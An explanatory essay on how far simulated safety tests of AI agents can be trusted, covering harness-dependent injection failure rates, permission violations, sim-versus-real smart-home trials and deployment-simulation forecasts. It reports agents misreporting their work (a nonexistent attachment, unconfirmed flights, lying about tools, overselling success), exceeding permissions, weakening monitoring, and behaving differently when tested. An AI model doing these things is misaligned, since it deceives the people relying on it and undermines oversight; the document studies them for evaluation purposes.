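In the first case, the developer should look for strong evidence that the simulation is valid. NASA grades such evidence from 0 to 4. A simulation with a sound design but no comparison with real data reaches level 1 at best. Level 2 requires agreement with measurements from a representative system, such as an earlier version of the product. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires it in actual operation, over the full range of conditions.

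The developer cannot reach level 4 before launch but can change the decision. A backup reduces the harm from a wrong deletion, but the table shows that the decision stays in the red zone while the simulation is the only evidence. Supervised use then adds real data, so the decision depends less on the simulation. Neither step would help with an agent that can send private data to strangers, because no backup can undo that.

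Under this scheme, a team can lower the influence grade from 5 to 4 by citing credible results from another model. But two harness simulations that use the same language model to invent their scenarios may leave out the same situations, so their agreement adds little evidence. The grades also depend on the team's own judgment, and a team that wants to launch has a reason to choose low ones.

### Driving tests in simulation and on a track

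Automated driving is a useful comparison because engineers can repeat a simulated test with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a simulator to search for situations in which an automated car might endanger a pedestrian, then recreated some of them on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the other 6.7% were false clearances, meaning that the car passed in simulation but failed on the track.

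The simulator's passes therefore look more trustworthy than its failures, but part of the difference may reflect how many of the track runs were safe. The smallest counts that would produce these percentages are 5 of 8 for failures and 14 of 15 for passes. With those counts, 17 of the 23 track runs would have been safe, so a pass in simulation would have raised the chance of a safe run from 74% to 93%. The exact 95% intervals would be wide, from 24% to 91% for failures and from 68% to 99.8% for passes. A different selection of cases could change both rates even if the simulator stayed the same.

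Regulators now ask for evidence about the simulator as well as the car. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can use simulated tests if they show that their tools are credible. However many kilometres they simulate, they have to document the tools' capabilities and limits, verify the software, validate its results against physical tests, and show that the people running the tools have the necessary training and experience.

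### When a learned simulator's verdict counts

These rules suit simulators that engineers build from models of known parts, such as a tyre or a camera. Some newer simulators are *world models*, which learn from recorded driving to generate video of what would happen after each action. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing procedures do not cover world models, because the simulator is itself an unchecked product of training. The paper proposes five levels of evidence, each requiring the ones below it.

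A language model that plays the part of a server in a harness test is also a learned simulator. The right-hand column extends the levels to that case, which the paper does not discuss:

| Level | What the developer must show for driving | Equivalent for an imitated server |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | The replies look like a real server's |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes | A deleted file is missing from later listings |
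| L2 | Within declared conditions and a maximum duration, outcomes match reality; the simulator detects and refuses anything else | Replies match a real server's for listed commands and session lengths; the test stops at any other command |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure | Testers can tell whether the imitation or the agent caused the harm |
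| L4 | Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Gates that do well with the imitation also do well with real servers |

No verdict is admissible at L0 or L1. At L2, a verdict is valid within the declared conditions, but it counts as evidence of real-world safety only at L4.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. Vista's video was closer to real footage on both measures of visual quality. But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of cases, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% by chance. Epona also stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 3.2 seconds on average, twice as long as Vista. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that realistic output does not guarantee correct reactions.

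The test also shows how little L1 requires. Vista passed because it did better than chance, although it carried out the wrong manoeuvre two times in three. For L4, the paper requires a correlation between simulated and real results, but the correlation would be perfect even if every gate's real miss rate were three times its simulated one. L4 is therefore better evidence for ranking harnesses than for estimating how often one will fail.

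Oefinger and colleagues also describe an "action-coverage gap". A world model trained on recordings of human drivers learns what follows the actions those drivers took, so it is unreliable for actions they rarely or never took. Models that imitate tools probably have the same problem. Ordinary server logs contain few commands that wipe a database, so a model trained on them is likely to be least accurate for the commands a safety harness most needs to stop.

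The scheme remains a proposal. Its developers acknowledge that nobody has shown the levels to be sufficient or in the right order. General methods for detecting inputs outside the declared conditions don't yet exist, and L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce.

### Agents without a fixed validation domain

All of these methods depend on knowing where the checked range ends. For Crater, the range was a short table of sizes, densities and speeds. A coding agent works with requests, files and web pages in ordinary language, and nobody can list all the variables that might affect its behaviour. Critics can therefore object that a software agent has no checked range with clear limits, and that engineering standards do not apply to it.

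Developers can create a boundary by restricting the agent. If fixed rules and a sandbox let the agent delete files only in one folder, the reviewing model has to judge far fewer kinds of action than if the agent could run any command. This makes the agent less useful, and it doesn't restrict what users write or what the files contain. But it limits the possible harm, and developers can test that limit directly.

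Oefinger and colleagues suggest a statistical boundary instead. A world model's range depends on its training data, so its developer should describe those data and detect inputs that differ from them. One technique, conformal prediction, can flag unusual inputs with a guaranteed error rate, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing inputs deliberately, and may choose ones that look ordinary. The technique is therefore better suited to detecting new kinds of use than to stopping attacks.

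Engineers could also reply that their own domains are less clear than the objection assumes. Crater's tests used single tiles, but the shuttle's tiles sat in groups, and the numerical limits on size and speed did not reflect this difference. The designers of Sleipner A used software developed for earlier platforms of the same type. These examples show that a list of limits can leave out something important, but they don't make an agent's domain easier to define.

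Untested cases inside the domain are a harder problem. NASA's definition of the domain includes all the points between the tested ones. That is reasonable for a concrete wall, since a wall that holds at 50 and 60 metres of water will almost certainly hold at 55. The same consistency can't be assumed of a reviewing model, because it may approve a command after one wording of a request and refuse it after another that means the same.

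Developers can avoid assuming that behaviour varies smoothly by defining the domain as a population of sessions, such as all deletion requests from business customers to a given version of the product. They can then estimate the average error rate from a random sample of those sessions, however erratic the individual verdicts are. The sample has to come from ordinary use, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The estimate also goes out of date when the customers, the model or the rules change.

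Before launch there are no real sessions to sample. Developers can use sessions from an earlier version or a similar product, but they have to argue that the differences don't matter. They can also follow NASA's rule for results from outside the range where a model was checked. For example, a developer whose test sessions lasted at most 20 steps would report that limit, say how much longer real sessions are likely to be, and explain how the extra length could affect the miss rate.

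## What counts as a pass, and whether it holds on real devices

A pass applies only to the configuration used in the test, the outcome the scorer checked and the moment it checked. If any of the three changes, a system that passed may fail. Benchmarks from 2026 show how much results depend on the harness and the scoring method. A study of smart-home devices compares simulated passes with what a camera captured in a real home.

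### The same model in different harnesses

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in which some of the material contained a hostile instruction. An agent failed if it did what the instruction was meant to achieve. Four language models ran in all three of the agent harnesses under test, with three runs of every task. Their failure rates were:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
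|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 failed more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. No harness was safest for every model. Hermes had the lowest failure rate of the three harnesses with MiniMax M3 but the highest with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

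The fourfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because GLM-5.2's rates varied by only a few points between repetitions. Scoring errors can't explain all of it either. A language model scored the runs, and its scores matched fixed checks on 89.7% of a sample. Even if it erred equally often in both harnesses and every error widened the gap, GLM-5.2's true rates would be about 44% and 23%, still almost a twofold difference.

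It is less clear which part of the harness matters. Bai and colleagues noticed that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a text came from and who authorised it. But they did not vary these features one at a time, so it is still a guess that these features matter.

Models are not reliably safer in their own developer's harness. Liu and colleagues scored how well agents kept to their permissions from 0 to 1, with serious violations counting more. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.34 in OpenClaw to 0.43 in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.38 to 0.53. But GPT-5.4 fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex, where it took many more actions and so had more opportunities to overstep.

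Larger comparisons have had broadly similar results. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, tested 51 combinations of models and harnesses on coding tasks. The choice of harness affected the safety of strong models more than that of weak ones, which caused harm in every harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) measured task scores instead of safety and found that the best harness for a model depended on the kind of task. It covered 66 configurations but counted only one run per task, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

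Gertler and colleagues conclude that a benchmark report should identify both the model and the harness configuration. Developers of a permission gate have an additional reason to report both, because a different model or control loop will propose different actions for the gate to judge. A miss rate measured with one agent may not hold with another, even if the gate is unchanged.

### Violations that the final result does not show

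Liu and colleagues look for violations that happen on the way to a correct result. They log every tool call, every record the agents open and every message between agents, and they keep these logs where the agents can't see or change them. After the run, the researchers compare the logs with rules the agents never saw.

Among the ten configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82, but ranked only seventh in keeping to its permissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw ranked ninth in completion and first in keeping to its permissions. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether the test scores finished work or permissions. In most configurations, the weakest point was access to records. The agents tended to choose a suitable tool and then use it on a file or customer record outside their task. Violations also accumulated as runs grew longer,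 so a test made of short tasks is likely to understate them.

The evidence of harm can lie in the record of what the agent did, in the files and databases it changed, or in both. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared two judges that used the same language model. One read the agent's record, while the other inspected the environment after the run. For 127 real harms, the results were:

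| | Found in the environment | Not found in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the record | 66 | 10 |
| Not found in the record | 33 | 18 |

A tester who read only the records would have found 76 of the 127 harms, or 60%. Inspecting the environment as well would have raised this to 109, or 86%. Both judges missed the other 18, which the researchers knew about only because they had separately established what happened in each run.

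Giving a single judge more to read does not necessarily help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model that read the full transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed rules had caught. When it was also given the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small and the test used only one judge model, but the result suggests that when a violation has an exact definition, such as a forbidden value in a tool call, a few lines of code can score it better than a language model.

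An agent can also avoid harm because it is too incompetent to reach the dangerous step, so a weaker agent might look safer than a capable one. Feng and colleagues therefore paired each risky task with a harmless twin that required the same work, and counted a safety result only if the agent could complete the twin. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

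### Whether the records can support the result

A reader can check which configuration and which outcome a pass refers to only if the tester kept the right records. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring a result by whether someone who was not there could reconstruct the agent's decision. The proposal lists eight properties that a safety claim may depend on:

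- the action taken
- the permission in force
- what the monitor saw
- the policy that applied
- who or what was responsible
- whether anyone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the specific claim
- any signs that the agent knew it was in a test

Each property has a list of required items, and its score is the share of those items that the records contain and link to the decision:

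*r* = items present and linked / items required

A claim then receives the lowest score among the properties it depends on. For example, the permission property requires a record of the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the person whose authority the agent was using. If a gate test recorded every detail of its commands but only the first two permission items, a claim that depended on both properties would score 0.5. An average would give 0.75 and hide that nobody could tell why the gate approved a command.

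The software released with the proposal is simpler. It makes twelve checks, scores each 0, 0.5 or 1, and averages the scores. Four records of agent runs scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and the highest score went to a record invented for the demonstration. None of the three real records specified the exact model version, so a reader could not establish which configuration produced the result. None met the conditions for replaying the decision either.

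A second tool checks whether a monitor scored each risky step. Two invented records name the same monitor, which scored all three risky steps in the first record but only one of three in the second. Someone who checked only that a monitor was present would have treated the two runs as equally well supervised.

The proposal has been tested on only four inputs, which are too few to show that the scores separate strong evidence from weak, and one researcher chose the required items. A complete record can also document a wrong verdict, because the score measures whether a decision can be reconstructed, not whether it was correct. For now, the list of required items is more useful than the score.

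### The same scenarios in two pipelines

Even with good records, another team may not get the same result. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested this on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee or processing a refund, in which an agent had to handle sensitive data with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times with each of three models (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

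The institutes used the same scenarios, the same scoring criteria and the same language model as both judge and simulated user, but the rest of their setups differed. In Singapore's pipeline, the agent and the simulated user took turns, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The institutes also set different limits on run length, and Korea used live services for some tools that Singapore imitated.

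The two pipelines differed most for the model the institutes call Model B, on the six scenarios written by Singapore. The model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. For the other five combinations of model and scenario set, the pipelines differed by less than 5 percentage points.

Almost all of the large difference came from correctness. Model B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60, so the safety result replicated closely even though the agent completed less of its work. Someone who saw only the combined score would conclude that the safety result had failed to replicate, which is why safety and task success need separate scores.

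Reports of safety scores should also state how many criteria the test never reached. If an agent sends no email, nobody can judge whether the email would have leaked a password, so the institutes marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the scores. With Model C on Korea's scenarios, Singapore's pipeline excluded 2.5% of the safety criteria this way and Korea's excluded 19.1%. The two pipelines' safety scores therefore cover different sets of risks, although the scenarios were the same.

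In one run, the agent read only the titles of some reports and never opened the text that contained sensitive data. The judge model rated this as an effective protective measure. A human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent never had to remove any sensitive data. The human's label is better for forecasting, since an agent that did open the reports might have leaked the data.

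Agents also described actions they had not taken. One told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached to an email that had no attachment. Another entered two flights in a calendar as confirmed without having seen a booking confirmation. A scorer that relied on the agents' messages would have passed both.

### A simulated pass and a real light

All these tests stayed inside a test environment, so they could not show whether a pass would hold outside it. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured this by running the same scenarios in a simulator and in a real home. They define two quantities. For a given scenario and a stated property, let *V*(sim) be the simulator's verdict and *V*(real) the verdict from the real devices. Then

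verdict fidelity = P(*V*(sim) = *V*(real))

false clearance risk = P(*V*(real) = fail | *V*(sim) = pass)

Verdict fidelity counts errors in both directions, while false clearance risk counts only wrong passes. In the driving experiment described earlier, the false clearance risk was 6.7%, and the smallest possible counts give a verdict fidelity of 83% (19 of 23 cases).

SimuHome simulates a home full of connected devices. The researchers sent matching commands to the simulator and to a real home, then compared the results. The real home had ordinary smart lights and battery-powered door sensors, and used Home Assistant, a program that controls such devices. The researchers used a camera to check the real lights because the home's software might report their state incorrectly.

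Before each session, the camera's picture had to be brighter with the light on than with it off by at least 20 times the normal variation between frames. Changing daylight made the camera unreliable, and the researchers had to discard two early sessions. When the camera or another source of evidence was inadequate, they recorded no verdict instead of assuming that the devices had agreed with the simulator.

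They checked four outcomes of each command. The simulator passed all 240 light trials on all four. The last column adds an invented parallel from software, in which an agent cancels a leaked access key:

| Outcome | What had to be true of the light | Real failures out of 240 | Parallel for a cancelled key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The change had registered when the command returned | 240 | The cancellation has registered when the command returns |
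| Reported state | The home's software listed the new state at the moment of checking | 20 | The list of keys shows it as cancelled |
| Observable effect | The camera saw the new state at the moment of checking | 42 | A login with the key fails at that moment |
| Settled effect | The light was in the right state after time to settle | 0 | A login fails once the change has reached every server |

Because the simulator never returned a failing verdict, verdict fidelity here is one minus the false clearance risk. That risk was 100% for completion, 8.3% for reported state, 17.5% for the observable effect and zero for the settled effect. All four figures come from the same 240 commands.

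The failures depended heavily on how soon after a command the researchers checked the lights. The camera showed wrong states only after commands to switch a light off, and only at delays of up to a quarter of a second. This fits lights that fade instead of going dark at once. The home's software was wrong only at the shortest delay, a twentieth of a second. The 17.5% therefore depends on the delays the researchers chose, and is not a general failure rate for the home. If they had added another 240 trials with longer delays, and all had passed, it would have fallen to 8.75%.

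For most purposes, a light that takes a quarter of a second to go out hasn't failed, and the simulator was right about the final state every time. If the trials were independent, 240 passes would put the risk of it being wrong about that state below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Anyone who only needs the light to end up off could have relied on the simulator in this home.

The delay matters when something else happens in the meantime. An agent that checks the light too early may repeat the command or report a fault. In the software parallel, someone could still use the leaked key between the reported and the real cancellation. Other delays were much longer than a quarter of a second. After someone turned on a television in the home by other means, the software still listed the old state for at least about 160 seconds. An agent relying on the list during that time would have acted on false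 information.

Even in a simulation, a test's result can depend on when the device is checked. Zhan and colleagues cite a result from SimuHome's developers, in which waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%, with no change in what the agent did. A test report that records only "the light was off" therefore leaves out when the light was checked, which can change the result.

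### Predicting which passes will fail

Measuring every scenario on real devices would defeat the purpose of simulation. Zhan and colleagues therefore tried to learn from some real trials which other passes were likely to fail. They ran 586 calibration trials and grouped the passes by the outcome checked, the type of action (such as on or off) and the devices involved. For each group they estimated the risk as

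risk = (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of passes in the group and *k* is how many of them failed in reality. The added terms stop a small group from producing an estimate of exactly zero. For example, no failures in 10 trials gives a risk of 4.5%. The researchers then froze this risk profile, so that they could not adjust it after seeing new results.

They tested it on a type of scenario they had not measured on real devices, in which opening or closing a door operated a lamp. The passes in this test came from the real Home Assistant software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test therefore shows whether the profile could predict failures when moving from virtual to physical devices, which is a smaller step than moving from a simulator to a home.

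The researchers scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower is better. They ran a first group of three sessions with 36 trials, then a second group of eight sessions with 96 trials. The scores below are for what the camera saw:

| Predictor | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
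| Trusting every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Rates by devices and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

In all eleven sessions, the profile beat the predictor that used only devices and delay. This is good evidence that some false clearances follow a pattern, but that predictor was easy to beat because it could not distinguish switching a light on from switching it off. All of the observable failures in the calibration trials with lights had come from switching off.

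The lookup did have this information, since it recorded how long each device had taken to respond to each action. In the first group the profile did better than the lookup, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the second group the lookup did better in seven of the eight sessions, and its score was less than half the profile's.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that different conditions explain the reversal. Daylight varied naturally in the first group, while in the second they controlled it with curtains and ran all eight sessions in one day. Stable conditions favour a method that stores exact delays, but one based on broader categories might do better when conditions change. They present this as a hypothesis, and the data also fit the simpler view that the lookup is the better predictor.

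The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers planned the second group of sessions after seeing the results of the first. Six of the eight sessions in the second group produced the same pattern of passes and failures across their 12 trials, so they are closer to one experiment repeated six times than to six separate tests.

The lookup may offer the more useful lesson for a developer testing a harness. If real conditions are stable and the developer can take a few measurements, a simple table of how the real tools behave can predict failures very well. For example, the developer could measure how long each production service takes to apply a change, then check whether the simulated test allowed for that time.

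### Two simulators that agreed

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a second simulator could serve as a cheaper check than measuring real devices. They used S5-HES, a smart-home simulator from a different research team, and compared its verdicts with 160 of the real trials they had already recorded. Whenever both simulators produced a verdict, the verdicts matched, including on the trials that had failed on real devices.

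How much a second pass should reassure us depends on whether the second simulator would have caught the failure. Suppose that 17.5% of the trials cleared by one simulator fail. If a second simulator catches 80% of those failures and never rejects a good trial, its pass lowers the risk to about 4%:

0.175 × 0.2/(0.175 × 0.2 + 0.825) ≈ 0.04

If the second simulator passes every trial that the first one wrongly passed, the risk stays at 17.5%. S5-HES could check the observable effect in 120 trials, and it passed all 21 that had failed in reality. Presumably both simulators treat a light as off as soon as the command has run, so neither can detect a light that is still fading.

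Requiring both simulators to pass lowered the false clearance risk for the observable effect from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because 40 trials dropped out. Those trials had a delay of a twentieth of a second, and S5-HES gave no verdict on them because it advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Dropping them made a larger difference for reported state. They included all 20 failures, so S5-HES had a perfect record on the other 120 trials. A false clearance risk is therefore misleading without the number of cases in which the simulator gave no verdict.

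Separate authorship was not enough to make these simulators independent, and it is not enough for safety harness test suites either. Two suites by different companies may both assume that a tool call takes effect immediately, or that a human approver always reads the request. Singapore and Korea built their pipelines separately but used the same model as judge and simulated user, so agreement between their results could not reveal that model's mistakes. Disagreement is more informative because at least one result must be wrong, and the tester can find out why.

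### Live agents and other buildings

The 240 light trials followed fixed plans, but Zhan and colleagues also ran agents that chose their own actions. One agent, which planned its steps in advance, carried out the intended scenario in all 32 trials with real devices. Every trial passed in the simulator. The real-device failures followed the earlier pattern: 32 trials failed when judged by completion, 4 by reported state, 12 by the observable effect and none by the settled effect.

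An agent that decided step by step followed the scenario in only 23 of 32 trials (72%). The researchers had required at least 80%, so they reported no failure rate for it. When an agent acts differently in simulation and in reality, a difference in outcome is weak evidence about the simulator.

This problem also depended on the configuration. In simulated runs with the same local language model, agents with custom control loops followed the scenarios in 52% to 88% of cases, while the Hermes harness did so every time. The step-by-step agent also reached 100% after a change of model and the service that ran it. A developer may therefore have to change the configuration before comparing simulated and real results, and the result will then apply to the changed configuration.

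The predictions about which passes would fail come from one home, with 132 trials in eleven sessions. The physical tests used lights, sensors and a few other harmless devices. A heater that stays on after an agent reports that it is off would be a much more serious false clearance, but nobody tested one.

Zhan and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the comparison in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials). They found no failures of reported state, settled effect or completion at either site. The cameras there could not measure events shorter than a second, so they did not test the observable effect at short delays, which had produced 42 failures in the first home. They also did not test the risk profile or the agents at these sites.

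There were no failures because the lamp-control software at both sites changed a lamp's listed state only after the device had confirmed the change, so it could not list a lamp as off too early. The second home also had a device whose software reported changes 50 to 500 milliseconds before they happened. Whether a reported state can be trusted therefore depends on how each device confirms a command. A developer can check this for each tool without estimating a failure rate for whole buildings.

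## Where the test scenarios come from

Zhan and colleagues ran identical scenarios in a simulator and in a real home, so the choice of scenarios could not explain the differences they found. With most safety harnesses, the choice of scenarios can explain differences between simulated and real results, because a simulated failure rate is an average over scenarios that somebody chose. Developers write scenarios by hand, generate them with a language model, or take them from records of real use, and the same gate can have very different failure rates on scenarios from each source.

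### The population behind a failure rate

If a tester writes 100 attack scenarios and a gate misses four, its miss rate is 4% on those scenarios. They are not a random sample of any larger set, except perhaps of what this tester would have written with more time. Handwritten scenarios are still a good way to check for a known danger. If an earlier version deleted backups, a developer can write ten scenarios about backups and see what the new version does, even if requests involving backups are rare.

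Developers also collect real cases that went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A new model can do well on these prompts and still fail on others. For example, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime. From this, Williams and colleagues estimated that it would fail 0.7 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but the actual figure was 11.4.

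A language model can write thousands of scenarios from one set of instructions. The failure rate then describes the population of scenarios that this model would produce from those instructions. The tester can draw as many scenarios from this population as the budget allows, so the usual formulas for standard errors apply. New instructions or a different model would create a new population.

Generated scenarios can be useful without resembling real traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. These tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for reading tool calls. Such bugs appear with almost any mix of customers. Nubank uses the simulation to improve its agents but bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

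Records of real use give a rate for one product, its users and a particular period, and the rate can be very different in another real population. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, applied the same automatic judges to 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The sessions used different models, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer who used one collection to forecast the other would still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

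An unrepresentative test can also make a product look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests.

### Changing the mix without new runs

Auto-review's overall miss rate, as calculated earlier, depended on the mix of cases in the test. If the mix is wrong, a developer can often correct the result by calculation:

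overall rate = Σ *w*(*c*) × *r*(*c*)

where *r*(*c*) is the miss rate in category *c* and *w*(*c*) is that category's share of all harmful actions. Take an invented test with 500 unauthorised deletions and 500 unauthorised uploads of private data. The gate misses 10 deletions (2%) and 100 uploads (20%), or 11% overall. If deletions make up 95% of real harmful actions, the corrected rate is 2.9%, and if they make up 10%, it is 18.2%.

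The shares are hard to find because they have to describe harmful actions in real use. A log from an earlier version shows what share of all commands were deletions, but deletions might be a much larger share of the harmful ones. A developer who doesn't know the shares can say only that the overall rate lies between 2% and 20%. That range is still informative, because a gate whose rate is below the limit even in its worst category would pass with any mix of those categories.

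Reweighting corrects the mix of categories, but not differences between test cases and real cases within a category. If every deletion in the test names the folder outright, while real agents often hide the name in a variable, the 2% miss rate may be wrong for real deletions. Reweighting also can't account for a category the test left out, because that category has no measured miss rate.

The overall rate can also be imprecise. If a test contained 990 deletions and 10 uploads, but uploads made up 90% of real harm, the overall rate would depend almost entirely on the 10 uploads.

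### Replaying real conversations through a new model

If testers draw their scenarios at random from real traffic, each kind of request appears about as often as users make it, and nobody has to estimate the shares. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses this idea to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. It has five steps:

1. *Sample.* Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form a *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
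2. *Regenerate.* Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. *Audit.* Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. *Estimate.* Fix the grading instructions for each known category and count how many replies fall into it. The share is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

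Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business customers, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files. The forecasts and the "real" rates therefore both describe only the remaining traffic.

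The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty and conduct, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. A language model graded the replies both before and after release. If that model consistently overlooked a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the measured outcome would both be too low and could still match.

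### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a content category had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

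The difference shrinks under other reasonable ways of counting. Three of the 13 cases concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts. Those prompts therefore predicted no direction, which counted as an error. Without these three cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For all 27 changes, large and small, Williams and colleagues report 20 against 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts they fixed before seeing the outcomes, each method got 7 of 9 directions right.

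Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from the large differences between categories. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so any method that predicts a high rate for the first and a low rate for the second will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation, and 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

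Williams and colleagues had registered a test against this "no change" forecast and another against Challenging Prompts. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found errors in the figures for both rival methods and corrected them, although this made their own method look worse. The table gives the *p*-values, where a small value means that luck alone would rarely make deployment simulation look this much better:

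| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Rival figures corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Deployment simulation did not do better than "no change" at any stage. It probably did better than Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the data. The forecasts made before release were not significantly better than "no change" or Challenging Prompts.

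A few common categories decided the comparison with "no change", because the scoring rule gives them the most weight. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | "No change" | Deployment simulation | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

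The test depends too heavily on single categories to settle which method is better. Deployment simulation would have had the better average score if the fabricated facts category had been left out. Leaving out lying about tools, the category where it did best, would have more than doubled the margin by which it lost.

Unlike a "no change" forecast, deployment simulation can warn of a new problem. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful when behaviour changes, although a developer can't know before release which categories will change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

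### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Deployment simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate. A developer who trusted the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

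Williams and colleagues traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Let *A* be its real rate, *B* the rate in this replay, and *C* the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2. Then

*C*/*A* = (*B*/*A*) × (*C*/*B*)

The ratio *B*/*A* reflects the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the surrounding software differs. The ratio *C*/*B* reflects the change in conversations. The two errors can partly cancel, as in some of the COVID-19 projections.

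The environment mattered most for the worst forecasts. A perfect environment would have left no category with an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this, and they also tested imitated tools on coding sessions.

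A developer can run a similar check before launch by replaying the current model's past conversations through that same model. If the replay does not reproduce the known rates, the error comes from the simulator, and its forecasts for a new model will probably be wrong too.

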